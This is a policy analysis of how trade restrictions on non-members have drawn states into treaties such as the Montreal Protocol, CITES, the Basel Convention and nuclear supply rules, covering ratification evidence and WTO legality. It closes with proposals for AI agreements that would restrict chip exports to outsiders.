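A trade threat can also apply to all the states that share a resource, parties and non-parties alike. In 2009, after campaigns by environmental groups, the countries fishing for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic faced a possible ban on international trade in the fish. They caught about 50,000 tonnes a year from 1998 to 2007. By 2010 the catch had fallen to 10,000 tonnes, in line with scientific advice.

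In *Can the Threat of Economic Sanctions Ensure the Sustainability of International Fisheries?* (2020), Selles, Bonhommeau, Guillotreau and colleagues turned this case into a game for 51 students in Montpellier. In groups of three, each student played a country sharing a fish stock of 520,000 tonnes. Each year, every player announced a non-binding planned catch, then chose an actual catch of up to 50,000 tonnes. The stock could grow by at most 30,000 tonnes a year, so three players taking the maximum catch would soon deplete it.

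Some groups played without the threat of a trade ban. In other groups, every player paid a large fixed cost, representing a trade ban, whenever the stock was below a certain level. Some of these groups knew the exact level, and others knew only a range.

Without the threat, every group fished the stock down to about 100,000 tonnes, where fishing no longer made a profit. With the threat, players showed more restraint and left more fish in the sea. The odds of a player taking the selfish catch, the one that earned the most that year, were about 2.6 times as high without the threat as with it. Players showed the most restraint when they did not know exactly where the penalty would start.

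Selles and colleagues had predicted the opposite. In their model, players cooperate because they fear that cheating will lead everyone to fish the stock down until no profit is left. A penalty that starts at a higher stock level gives players a reason to stop at that level. A breakdown of cooperation then does less damage, so fear of it should deter less cheating. The students evidently did not reason this way, perhaps because a visible penalty was easier to think about than a long chain of future punishments.

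The threat still failed in 14 of the 34 games, in which players crossed the threshold and triggered the penalty. Players kept the stock near its most profitable level in only three games, all with the threat. Average profits were lower with the threat than without it because so many players paid the penalty. Two groups deliberately wiped out the fish to end the session. The students earned an average of €2.94 on top of €6 for turning up, so some may not have cared much how they did.

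The design also limits how far the result applies to recruiting treaty members. In this game, a country that did not overfish still faced the ban if the other two did. Under a trade restriction on non-parties, each state can escape the restriction by joining the treaty, so the pressure applies to each state individually.

Selles and colleagues suggest combining trade restrictions with limits whose position is uncertain. That advice may not apply to treaties that ask states to contribute to a shared effort. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, report that groups trying to avoid a catastrophe stop cooperating when they don't know where its threshold lies. Their theory predicts that cooperation can survive a little uncertainty but not a lot. Selles and colleagues acknowledge the difference, noting that uncertainty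 seems to help when people take from a common stock and to hurt when they pay into a common fund.

Joining a pollution treaty more closely resembles making a contribution, and a government may prefer to wait if it cannot tell how many others must join before membership leaves it better off. The students in the linkage experiment did not face this uncertainty, because a printed table of payoffs showed them the tipping point.

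## Ratification data: did the trade bans bring countries in?

The United Nations has kept the date on which each state ratified the Montreal Protocol. If the trade bans brought states in, states should have hurried to join as each ban approached, and each new member should have led others to join sooner. States that traded heavily with members should also have joined earlier than similar states that did not.

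Other causes could have produced the same pattern. The treaty presented every state with the bans, aid and grace period together, and there was no version without bans for comparison. Aid and cheaper substitutes also arrived in roughly the same years as the bans.

### The pace of joining

The counts below come from the list of dates kept by InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties.

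| Year | New parties | Parties at year's end | Trade bans and aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1989 | 21 | 51 | Treaty takes effect (January) |
| 1990 | 13 | 64 | Import ban on main CFCs and halons (January); parties agree to create the Multilateral Fund (June) |
| 1991 | 8 | 72 | |
| 1992 | 24 | 96 | List of products containing CFCs takes effect (May) |
| 1993 | 34 | 130 | Export ban on main CFCs and halons (January); import ban on listed products (by May) |
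| 1994 | 15 | 145 | |
| 1995 | 5 | 150 | |
| 1996 | 10 | 160 | |

Thirty parties ratified before the treaty took effect, including the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and all twelve members of the European Community. In the OECD's table of twenty large and medium consumers, this first group accounted for 88 per cent of consumption in 1986. The bans are a weak explanation for why these parties joined, because there was not yet a bloc that could shut them out, though some of their governments may have expected the others to form one.

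Another 27 states ratified between January 1989 and June 1990, when the parties met in London and agreed to create the Fund. Only 21 ratified in the two years after that meeting, although the OECD wrote that participation increased rapidly once the Fund existed. Participation grew faster later, with 52 states joining between July 1992 and December 1993.

By July 1992 every country in the OECD's table had joined, so the countries that joined later were mostly small consumers. Many of them probably made no CFCs, and the export ban of January 1993 would have cut them off from every supplier in the treaty if they had stayed out. This fits the idea that the ban brought them in.

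The exact ratification dates give less support to the idea that the trade bans brought countries in. A ratification takes effect after 90 days, so a state had to ratify by 3 October 1992 to be a party when the export ban began. States did not rush to meet that deadline. Seven ratified in the three months before it, 11 in the next three months, and 14 in the three months after that. Perhaps their parliaments were slow, or some governments acted only once their suppliers had stopped selling.

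Other events in those months could also explain the timing. India joined in June 1992, the London Amendment took effect in August, and the Fund, until then provisional, became permanent in December. Seven of the 52 newcomers, among them Slovenia and Uzbekistan, were new states formed from Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union.

### Ratification as a game of timing

Counting ratifications cannot show whether one state's decision affected another's. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tried to measure this influence with a model that works roughly as follows:

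1. In every period, each government outside the treaty decides whether to join. The net benefit of membership grows over time, so a government acting alone joins once that benefit is greater than zero.
2. Other states' decisions can move that date. Ratifications speed one another up if each new member makes joining more attractive, and slow one another down if each new member makes free riding more attractive.
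3. The model gives more weight to some foreign ratifications than to others, for example to those of a state's main trading partners.
4. Wagner finds the strength of influence that best fits the actual dates, then changes or removes it in the model to see when states would have joined instead.

Suppose joining is worth −10 to a state at first and this value rises by 2 a year. The state joins after five years, when the value reaches zero. If its trading partners' membership adds 1 to the value, the state joins after four and a half years.

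Wagner found that countries' ratifications of the Montreal Protocol sped up ratification by others. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on ratification, reports that this effect shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days, which implies that a typical state would otherwise have taken about four and three-quarter years. Trade relationships accounted for an 11 per cent reduction, or about 190 days. Reputation and fairness also played a part, but economic dependence seems to have had the strongest effect. The causes may overlap, so reputation and fairness may explain more than the remaining 18 days.

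An effect of seven months is much smaller than the effect in the tipping model, where a state stays out for good unless it is threatened with lost trade. But Wagner's model assumes that membership becomes more attractive every year, so it is better suited to measuring delay than to finding out whether a state would otherwise never have joined.

The 11 per cent also doesn't isolate the effect of the bans. A state that trades heavily with members might join because it fears losing trade, because their companies demand CFC-free goods, or because their diplomats press it to join. Bellelli and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Schneider and Urpelainen of the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the European Union supported and the United States opposed. The more a country depended on one of the two, economically or diplomatically, the more closely it followed that power's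 position. Trade ties can therefore expose a state to political influence as well as the threat of a ban.

A comparison across treaties gives better evidence that the bans mattered. According to the same survey, Neumayer (2002) studied six treaties and 175 countries and found that countries' imports and exports were relevant to ratification only for three treaties that restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. They had no statistically significant effect for the Kyoto Protocol, the Cartagena Protocol or the biodiversity convention. If trading nations were more likely to join treaties in general, trade should have mattered for all six. However, six treaties is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their trade rules.

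### Why another study found little influence

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) also studied ratifications of the Montreal Protocol in *Why Cooperate?*, but reached a different conclusion. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying and found little sign that states influenced one another.

The results may differ partly because Beron and his co-authors modelled whether a state had ratified, while Wagner modelled when it did. A yes-or-no measure loses most of the information about timing. For example, 64 states had ratified by the end of 1990. If every one of them had taken 208 days longer, 57 would have ratified by then. An effect of that size would change the yes-or-no outcome for only seven states, and a statistical test could easily miss it.

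An early cut-off would also leave out the period when the bans had the most force. At the end of 1990, the export ban was still two years away and the parties had not yet finished their list of products. A cut-off at that date would count the many states that joined in 1992 and 1993 as non-members.

Wagner's method has the opposite weakness and may find influence where there was none. Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru all joined on 31 March 1993. They can hardly have been reacting to one another's ratifications that day, so a common cause is more likely. Researchers often try to reduce this problem by using earlier ratifications to predict later ones, but a cause that affects a whole region for several years can still look like influence between neighbours.

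Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, have since built a more flexible model, in which countries differ, may leave a treaty, and are unsure how much they will gain from others' ratifications. They fitted it to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In their simulations, mechanisms that make each ratification encourage others can bring full membership sooner. Trade bans are one possible mechanism, but the study does not isolate their effect because it pools many treaties.

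The finding about free riding is easier to reconcile with the bans having had an effect. Researchers would find little free riding if the bans had made it unprofitable, but also if states had good reasons to cut CFCs anyway. We therefore cannot tell from this finding which explanation is right.

### Evidence of a tipping point in the waste trade

Measuring how much trade a state gains or loses by joining as membership grows would test the theory more closely. Deltas and Thakur (2023) did this for the Basel Convention, whose members may trade hazardous waste with non-members only under equivalent side agreements. In *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, they used trade records to estimate how joining would change a country's waste trade.

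| Share of countries already in | Effect of joining on a country's waste trade |
|---|---|
| 50% | −42% |
| 60% | −26% |
| 70% | +2% |
| 80% | +54% |
| 90% | +159% |

Joining reduces a country's trade until somewhere between 60 and 70 per cent of countries are members, and increases it after that. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the tipping point is also above half, though their model includes the cost of cutting pollution as well as the effect on trade.

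Deltas and Thakur then tested whether countries with more trade to gain joined earlier. They did, and the result was clear in a model where governments look ahead but weak in some of the simpler tests. This is evidence that the mechanism can work in a real treaty, but it does not show how strongly the mechanism worked for CFCs, which a non-member might learn to make at home or replace.

### South Korea, China and India

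The OECD wrote in 1997 that many commentators thought the Montreal Protocol's trade bans had clearly influenced several countries' decisions to join. But it described the evidence in detail only for South Korea, drawing on a 1996 study by Duncan Brack.

South Korea joined while the parties could still have banned electronics made with CFCs. LegaCarta's ratification list, *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, dates South Korea's accession to 27 February 1992. That was less than three months before the list of banned products took effect. Aid is a less convincing explanation for South Korea's accession, because early estimates put the cost of giving up CFCs much higher than the money it could expect from the Fund.

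This evidence is still circumstantial. The OECD's $13.5 billion figure for South Korea's electronics exports is their full value, not just the part that parties would have stopped buying. The OECD also doesn't quote any Korean official on why the government joined. South Korea's other reasons for joining included public concern about the ozone layer, the ten-year grace period and technical help. Large multinational companies had also made clear they were giving up CFCs, so their suppliers might have had to change their methods even without a ban.

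Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia also exported electronics, and all three joined in 1989, before the Fund existed. Their early accession fits a fear of losing export markets, but nobody has shown that this was their motive.

China and India are the clearest cases of aid bringing countries in. Both had made money a condition of joining. China joined in June 1991, a year after the London meeting, and India joined a year later. The bans alone had not brought them in. Both had large home markets, so they had less reason than South Korea to worry about losing foreign customers.

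However, not every poor country needed the Fund to join. According to LegaCarta, more than twenty developing countries had joined before the London meeting, including Kenya, Nigeria, Malaysia, Thailand, Venezuela, Brazil and Chile. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adds Egypt, which ratified in August 1988. These dates contradict the OECD's claim that very few developing countries other than Mexico joined before the meeting. Some of these countries may have expected aid to follow, but they joined without waiting for it.

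Joining also required little of them at first, because the grace period let them increase their use of CFCs and halons for years. The OECD's table shows that between 1986 and 1994 consumption rose by 15 per cent in South Korea, nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India. A fairly weak threat or a fairly small payment could therefore have been enough to change a government's decision.

### What the later amendments add

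States must ratify each amendment separately, so the amendments give researchers more decisions to study. One comparison counts against the view that the trade bans were the main reason states ratified. Until 1997, the only trade ban attached to the Copenhagen Amendment covered HBFCs, a group of chemicals for which the OECD lists no identified uses. A state that stayed out of the amendment lost almost no trade, yet 72 countries ratified it in its first five years. The original Protocol, which banned trade in the main CFCs, had 83 parties after five years.

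Ratification of the amendment is not fully comparable with ratification of the Protocol, because countries considering the amendment had already joined the Protocol and set up offices to carry it out, and they may have expected stricter bans later. But many states evidently ratified the amendment without an immediate threat to their trade.

Trade agreements can also encourage ratification. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found 44 regional trade agreements that require their members to comply with the Montreal Protocol or control ozone-depleting chemicals. The earliest took effect in 1994. The 44 include the North American Free Trade Agreement, and 25 of them involve the United States, Canada or the European Union.

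Countries in trade agreements with these clauses ratified the Montreal Protocol's amendments faster. Countries in trade agreements without the clauses also ratified faster, but the link was weaker. Lundberg and colleagues think governments hurried to protect their gains from freer trade. Another possibility is that governments able to negotiate trade agreements are also quicker at getting treaties through parliament.

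The clauses also affected the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries used more of these chemicals after signing a trade agreement without such a clause, although they mostly stayed within the Montreal Protocol's limits. The clauses offset this increase. They worked about as well when members could not enforce them through the trade agreement's own dispute system, so fear of a penalty under the agreement cannot be the whole explanation.

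These results are about the amendments, since 145 parties had already joined the Protocol itself by the end of 1994. Lundberg and colleagues also point out that few economists have used modern methods to estimate the Protocol's causal effects.

### Self-interest, aid and cheap substitutes

The simplest explanation for why the first wave of rich states joined is that cutting CFCs brought them more benefits than costs. Birdal, in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection*, argues that the benefits to the United States of acting alone far exceeded the costs. Later research cited by the OECD suggests that by 2100 the treaty, as amended in Copenhagen, would prevent about 6,500 cases of skin cancer a year per million Americans, more than three times the skin cancer rate in the 1990s.

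The treaty may still have made a difference. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* projected countries' own policies forward from 1988 and found that without the Protocol, CFC production would have tripled over the next fifty years. The projection may be too high, because it extends trends from before companies had developed good substitutes. It also measures the effect of the whole treaty, not of the trade bans alone. Birdal's argument is also compatible with the bans having had an effect, since a country that gains so much from protecting the ozone layer has both the motive and the power to punish those who stay out.

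Evidence from other treaties supports the view that aid matters. Bellelli and colleagues report that Spilker and Koubi (2016) examined 220 treaties and 162 countries and found that states were more likely to ratify treaties that offered financial or technical help to developing countries. In Montreal's case, countries joined slowly in the two years after the London meeting, which is evidence against a quick effect from aid. But the Fund was slow to pay out money in its early years, and governments may have waited until they saw that it worked.

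Substitutes improved quickly during the same period. In 1989 DuPont expected alternatives without fluorocarbons to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected them to replace 49 per cent. Each year of delay therefore made membership cheaper, and some of the states that joined in 1993 might have joined without bans or aid.

Aid and cheap substitutes can also make a trade ban more effective. In the five-state model with trade worth 1 per partner, a state wants to join only if more than 87.5 per cent of the others have joined. If aid or a better substitute halves the gain from free riding, that threshold falls to about 69 per cent. The same ban could therefore have been too weak to bring in a government in 1989 but strong enough in 1993.

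## Comparison with other treaties, and the limits set by trade law

Nearly every state joined the Montreal Protocol, so it provides little evidence about when trade restrictions fail. Other agreements also restrict trade with non-parties, but some large states have stayed out of them for decades.

| Agreement | Rule on trade with outsiders | Exemptions | Notable outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES (endangered species) | Outsiders must supply papers comparable to the treaty's permits | No general exemption, but the papers are enough for most species | North Korea, Haiti, several small island states |
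| Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | Parties may not trade covered waste with outsiders | Separate agreements with equivalent standards | United States |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Parties may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with outsiders | Widely used chemicals, if the buyer's government certifies their use | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| Nuclear supply rules | Suppliers sell only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities | The five recognised nuclear powers, and India since 2008 | India, Israel, Pakistan |

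### Endangered species: trade with the right papers

CITES took effect in 1975 and covers more than 40,900 species of animals and plants. The Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026) explains that commercial trade in the species closest to extinction is generally illegal. About 97 per cent of listed species are in a less strict category, and traders can sell these abroad with an export permit. A government should issue the permit only if the trade will not harm the species' survival.

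Article X of CITES lets parties accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party. This is milder than Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, under which a non-party has to convince a meeting of the parties that it complies.

The parties to CITES observed in *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)* that illegal traders seemed to be avoiding member states and looking for routes through non-parties. They recommended accepting a non-party's documents only if these certify that a scientific institution has judged the export harmless to the species, and if the non-party has sent the treaty's secretariat up-to-date details of its authorities. For wild specimens of the most endangered species, they recommended allowing trade with non-parties only in special cases, such as when it helps conservation.

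The strongest pressure on an outsider came from a single importing country, the United States. Singapore, which had not joined CITES, was re-exporting rare animals without saying where they came from. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Imposes Wildlife Ban on Singapore*, the United States responded in 1986 by refusing all wildlife from Singapore, worth an estimated $17 million a year. About $12 million of this was tropical fish bred there, while the alleged illicit trade was worth only $3 million to $5 million. Most of the cost therefore fell on legitimate fish breeders, so the ban was a much larger threat than one limited to rare animals.

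An embassy official said Singapore had pledged to sign the treaty, and *About CITES*, a page from Singapore's parks agency (NParks), dates the country's membership to November 1986. *Singapore Outlaws the Sale Of Rhino Horns* (1993), an Associated Press report in the Phnom Penh Post, attributed the decision to American pressure. A year before its ban on Singapore, the United States had imposed a similar one on the Philippines, which was already a party. That ban lasted three days, until the Philippine government agreed to provide better documents.

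CITES also allows a party to reject the listing of a particular species, and other parties then treat it as a non-party for that species. In May 2025 Japan had 32 of these reservations, Iceland 23 and Norway 11, all for marine species. The three countries have used them to trade whale meat with one another, and trade restrictions do little harm to a state whose best customers are also treated as non-parties.

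Only nine members of the United Nations were outside CITES in June 2025, according to EncycloReader. The trade rule is mild, so it is hard to credit it with such wide membership. But a state that exports wildlife gains little by staying out, since its customers need nearly the same papers either way.

### Hazardous waste: a ban with side agreements

The Basel Convention's general rule is much stricter. Article 4 forbids parties to export covered waste to non-parties or import it from them (InforMEA, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*). But Article 11 allows this trade under separate agreements if their terms are "not less environmentally sound" than the treaty's own. Parties must notify the secretariat of these agreements. De Anzizu considers it a weakness that the Basel secretariat has less control over trade with non-parties than the CITES secretariat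 does.

By August 2024, 190 countries had joined the Basel Convention, but the United States had not. It signed the treaty in 1990, and the Senate approved it in 1992. Yang and Fulton (2016), in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*, argue that the main obstacle has been legal, although most people blame politics. Congress has not passed the legislation that would give the government adequate authority under American law to carry out the treaty. A trade restriction can make membership more attractive to a country as a whole without persuading its legislature to spend time on the necessary law.

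The restriction also affects the United States less than the treaty text suggests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste* lists an agreement with the other OECD members on waste destined for recycling and recovery, and separate agreements with Canada and Mexico. Three more agreements allow the United States to receive waste from Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines but not to send any there. The United States can therefore still legally trade waste with many of its richest trading partners. Deltas and Thakur estimate that joining greatly increases a typical country's waste trade once most others have joined, but this may not apply to a country with so many side agreements.

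The ban widened in January 2025. EPA's *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste* explains that the treaty, which had controlled only hazardous electronic waste, now also covers non-hazardous electronic waste. Buyers in most developing countries can therefore no longer legally import either kind from the United States.

Many shipments have gone to such countries regardless. An investigation by the Basel Action Network, a campaign group, alleged that ten American brokers exported more than 10,000 containers of discarded electronics between January 2023 and February 2025 (Eco-Business, *US e-waste exports to Asia may exceed US$1 billion, new report finds*). Most of that period was before the wider ban, but some of the destinations had their own bans. Fortune (2025) reports that containers went to Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates despite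 the treaty and national laws.

Jim Puckett of the Basel Action Network told Resource Recycling (2025) that exporting this waste from the United States is legal, but importing it from there is illegal. Customs officers in the receiving country therefore have to catch shipments that the exporter's government has no duty to stop. Under the Montreal Protocol's export ban, by contrast, the exporter's government is a party and can stop shipments before they leave.

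The Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, notes that Malaysia's rules on plastic waste explicitly bar imports from countries outside the Basel Convention. In April 2026 Malaysia went further with electronic waste and banned imports from every country. Mongabay's *Malaysia implements total e-waste import ban to curb toxic trade* (2026) links the ban to illegal recycling yards and falsified paperwork. A total ban is simpler to enforce, because nobody has to check where the waste came from, but it gives the United States no reason to join the treaty.

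### Chemical weapons: an industry that wanted its government to join

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that could be used to make them. Parties may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, only to other parties. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and since April 2000 parties have not been allowed to buy them from non-parties or sell them to non-parties. The parties later exempted consumer goods and products that contain only small amounts of these chemicals. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts, so parties may export them to a non-party if its government certifies what they are for.

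The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, but at the start of that month the United States had not ratified it. Opponents in the Senate argued that the most dangerous states would stay out or cheat, and that inspections would expose American companies' secrets. But the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented many of the companies that inspectors would visit, supported the treaty and warned that staying out could put about $600 million a year of exports at risk. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States ratified it the next day.

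The sum was only about 1 per cent of American chemical exports. Its political effect may have been larger, because it gave an industry that might have fought the inspections a reason to lobby for them. The United States also had little to gain by staying out, since a 1985 law had already committed it to destroying most of its chemical weapons. In the tipping model, a modest loss of trade can be enough to bring a state in when the benefit of staying out is small.

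The trade rule was only one of several arguments. Supporters also said that a non-party would have no say in running the inspections, and the Senate added 28 conditions to its approval. Nobody can tell from the vote whether the treaty would have failed without the threat to exports.

The same rule has not brought in states with stronger reasons to stay out. Israel signed the treaty but has not ratified it. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Egypt has linked its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons. Syria stayed out for years while the trade restriction applied to it, and joined in 2013 after a chemical attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes.

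### Nuclear supply and the exemption for India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. It allows nuclear trade with non-parties, but Article III requires safeguards on exports to any state other than the five. These are inspections and accounting to check that material is not diverted to weapons. A non-party could therefore import a reactor under safeguards and run a weapons programme elsewhere in the country.

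India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to sell nuclear material and reactors to states other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer put *all* its nuclear activities under safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan could not meet this condition without giving up their weapons programmes, so the suppliers' rule was much closer to a trade restriction on non-parties than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's own export rule was.

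It was also easier to change, because the group's guidelines are not a treaty and no legislature has to approve changes to them. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, describes the group as an informal body that works by consensus.

The rule did hurt India. By 2008 a uranium shortage was keeping its reactors at about half capacity. But India had its own reactor industry and valued its weapons far more than extra electricity, so it neither joined the treaty nor disarmed.

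The United States wanted closer ties with India, and several suppliers wanted to sell India reactors. After American lobbying, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on 6 September 2008 to exempt India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that had objected, and any one of them could have blocked the decision because the group decides by consensus.

In return, India promised to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, accept more intrusive inspections of its civilian programme, control its nuclear exports and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed free of inspection.

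Supporters could argue that more than thirty years of pressure had not brought India into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the exemption at least put more of its reactors under inspection. Critics replied that India now had the trade that other states had obtained by giving up nuclear weapons. The exemption was more generous than the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules, because India did not have to meet the Non-Proliferation Treaty's main obligation.

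Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China later built more reactors there, saying that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. A state that expects suppliers to give way eventually has less reason to join the treaty now, especially if it is a large market or a useful ally.

Size alone does not explain which outsiders joined. Singapore was small and joined CITES within months, but the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid a trade loss it could easily have absorbed. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite greater trade losses, because membership would have meant giving up its nuclear weapons. These few cases suggest that a trade restriction works best on states already nearly willing to join, and that powerful states can often negotiate exemptions. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, hoped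 that a similar rule could draw the United States further into the climate agreement due in 2015, but the Paris Agreement contains no such rule.

### Equal treatment in trade law

Most states belong to the World Trade Organization, whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Several GATT articles seem to forbid trade restrictions on non-parties. Article I requires a member to treat goods from every other member as well as it treats similar goods from any other country. Article XI prohibits most bans and quotas on imports and exports, and Article XIII requires a member that uses them to treat all countries alike.

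Suppose country A buys a chemical from country C, which has joined a treaty, but refuses the same chemical from country B, which has not. If all three belong to the WTO, B can complain that A is favouring C and that A's import ban would be illegal even if it applied to C as well.

A could not defend the ban just by saying that the treaty required it, because B never agreed to the treaty and so kept all its rights under the GATT. In 1996 a WTO committee suggested that two parties to an environmental treaty should first try to settle their trade disputes through that treaty. This suggestion does not help with disputes against non-parties, which are the states most likely to complain.

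### The exception for health and conservation

Article XX of the GATT allows some measures that would otherwise break its rules, including those "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and those relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A conservation measure must accompany limits on domestic production or consumption. Neither kind of measure may discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade.

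The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles as American law did. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource. But it ruled against the ban because the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and made a serious effort to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost in 2001.

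The ruling favours treaties that exempt non-parties if they do what members do. The OECD had made a similar point about the Montreal Protocol before the shrimp case, arguing that the discrimination did not depend on membership as such, because a non-party that complied could escape the bans. It also considered it relevant that the treaty rested on scientific assessments and broad international agreement, and that trade measures were only one part of a larger package. A complainant might still argue that the bans were unnecessary because the parties could have protected the ozone layer while restricting trade less.

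De Anzizu advises that rules for non-parties should mirror those that parties apply to one another, since harsher rules could look protectionist. But if the rules are identical, a state gains no trade by joining, which makes it harder to use trade to recruit members. CITES applies nearly the same rules to both groups, and its trade rule puts little pressure on outsiders. The Montreal Protocol let parties trade CFCs with one another for years after they stopped trading them with non-parties. The exemption for outsiders that comply is the best way to reconcile these aims, because only free riders lose trade.

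### The exception for security

Article XXI allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods supplied directly or indirectly to the military, or is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The nuclear exception gives the suppliers' rules a firm legal basis. Members may also act on their obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution could justify a trade ban.

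For decades, governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a claim under this article. A WTO panel first decided the question in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that the panel had no power to examine its security reasons.

The panel disagreed, and reasoned roughly as follows:

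1. Whether there is a war or emergency is a question of fact, which a panel can decide. An emergency means something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disagreements do not qualify.
2. The state decides for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith. The less the situation looks like armed conflict, the more clearly it must explain those interests.
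3. The measures must have a plausible connection to those interests. If they do, the state can judge for itself whether they are necessary.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the test. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claims that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they found no emergency serious enough to qualify.

A non-party trade restriction does not fit this category well. The article refers to action taken during an emergency, but the parties write the restriction in advance and apply it to all non-parties, including friendly states. Restrictions in a treaty against a serious military danger might be easier to justify under the category for arms and military supplies, but only for goods with a sufficient military connection.

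### Why nobody challenged Montreal's bans

By 1997 nobody had brought a trade dispute over the Montreal Protocol, and no WTO member is known to have done so since. The OECD thought a dispute had been most likely in the early years, when there were more non-parties. By 1997 only 24 states remained outside the treaty. They had a combined population of about 120 million, and none was a significant producer or consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals. A government that complained would also have had to challenge a treaty that most of the world supported, when it could escape the trade bans by joining the treaty or complying with it.

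The absence of a case suggests that trade bans can go unchallenged when a treaty is popular and has nearly universal membership, but it does not prove that the bans were legal. A small group of states that began restricting trade with large economies could expect a complaint much sooner.

Governments can also ask the WTO for a waiver in advance. The Kimberley Process, which aims to stop the sale of diamonds that finance rebel groups, bars participants from trading rough diamonds with non-participants. WTO members granted a waiver for these bans in 2003 and have renewed it several times. A waiver formally needs the support of at least three-quarters of the members, but the WTO normally decides by consensus, so WTO members outside a treaty could try to block a waiver for restrictions that would hurt them.

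### Export bans and services

Export restrictions can break the GATT just as import restrictions can, and the conservation exception is harder to use for exports. In 2014 the Appellate Body ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. China said it was conserving them, but the quotas did not restrict foreign and domestic users equally. Parties that denied a product to non-parties without limiting their own use would face the same objection, and would probably have to rely on the exceptions for health or security.

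No panel has yet decided how these rules apply to controls on AI chips (*Rationed Intelligence*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). China filed a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, but it has not led to a ruling.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services covers services sold across borders, such as cloud computing. It also requires equal treatment, but mainly protects foreign *suppliers*. If a party shut a non-party's cloud companies out of its market, the non-party would have clear grounds for complaint. Its case would be weaker if the party instead stopped its own companies from selling to customers in the non-party, because the services agreement has no general ban on export restrictions like the GATT's. A foreign company that rents computing power to supply its own services might still claim unequal treatment. The services agreement has exceptions for health and security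 similar to the GATT's, but none for conserving natural resources.

A state that wins a case may get little from it. The WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore prevent the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. When the system does work, its final remedy is permission for the winner to retaliate with trade restrictions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, outsiders retaliate anyway. An adverse ruling would matter more for legitimacy, since it would make retaliation lawful and might persuade hesitant parties not to carry out their threat to restrict trade.

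## Draft AI agreements that would restrict trade with outsiders

No AI treaty yet restricts trade with non-parties, but since 2023 researchers have proposed several that would. States could free ride on others' efforts to lower the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, as they could on efforts to protect the ozone layer. A state that stays outside a treaty may also attract AI companies looking for weaker rules.

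Most of the proposals rely on how hard it is to make AI chips. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them, so a few governments could decide who gets them.

### Two early proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of individual companies. A country would qualify if its oversight of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Certified countries could then refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling them AI chips. The plan was based on existing international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. It left out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expected slower progress.

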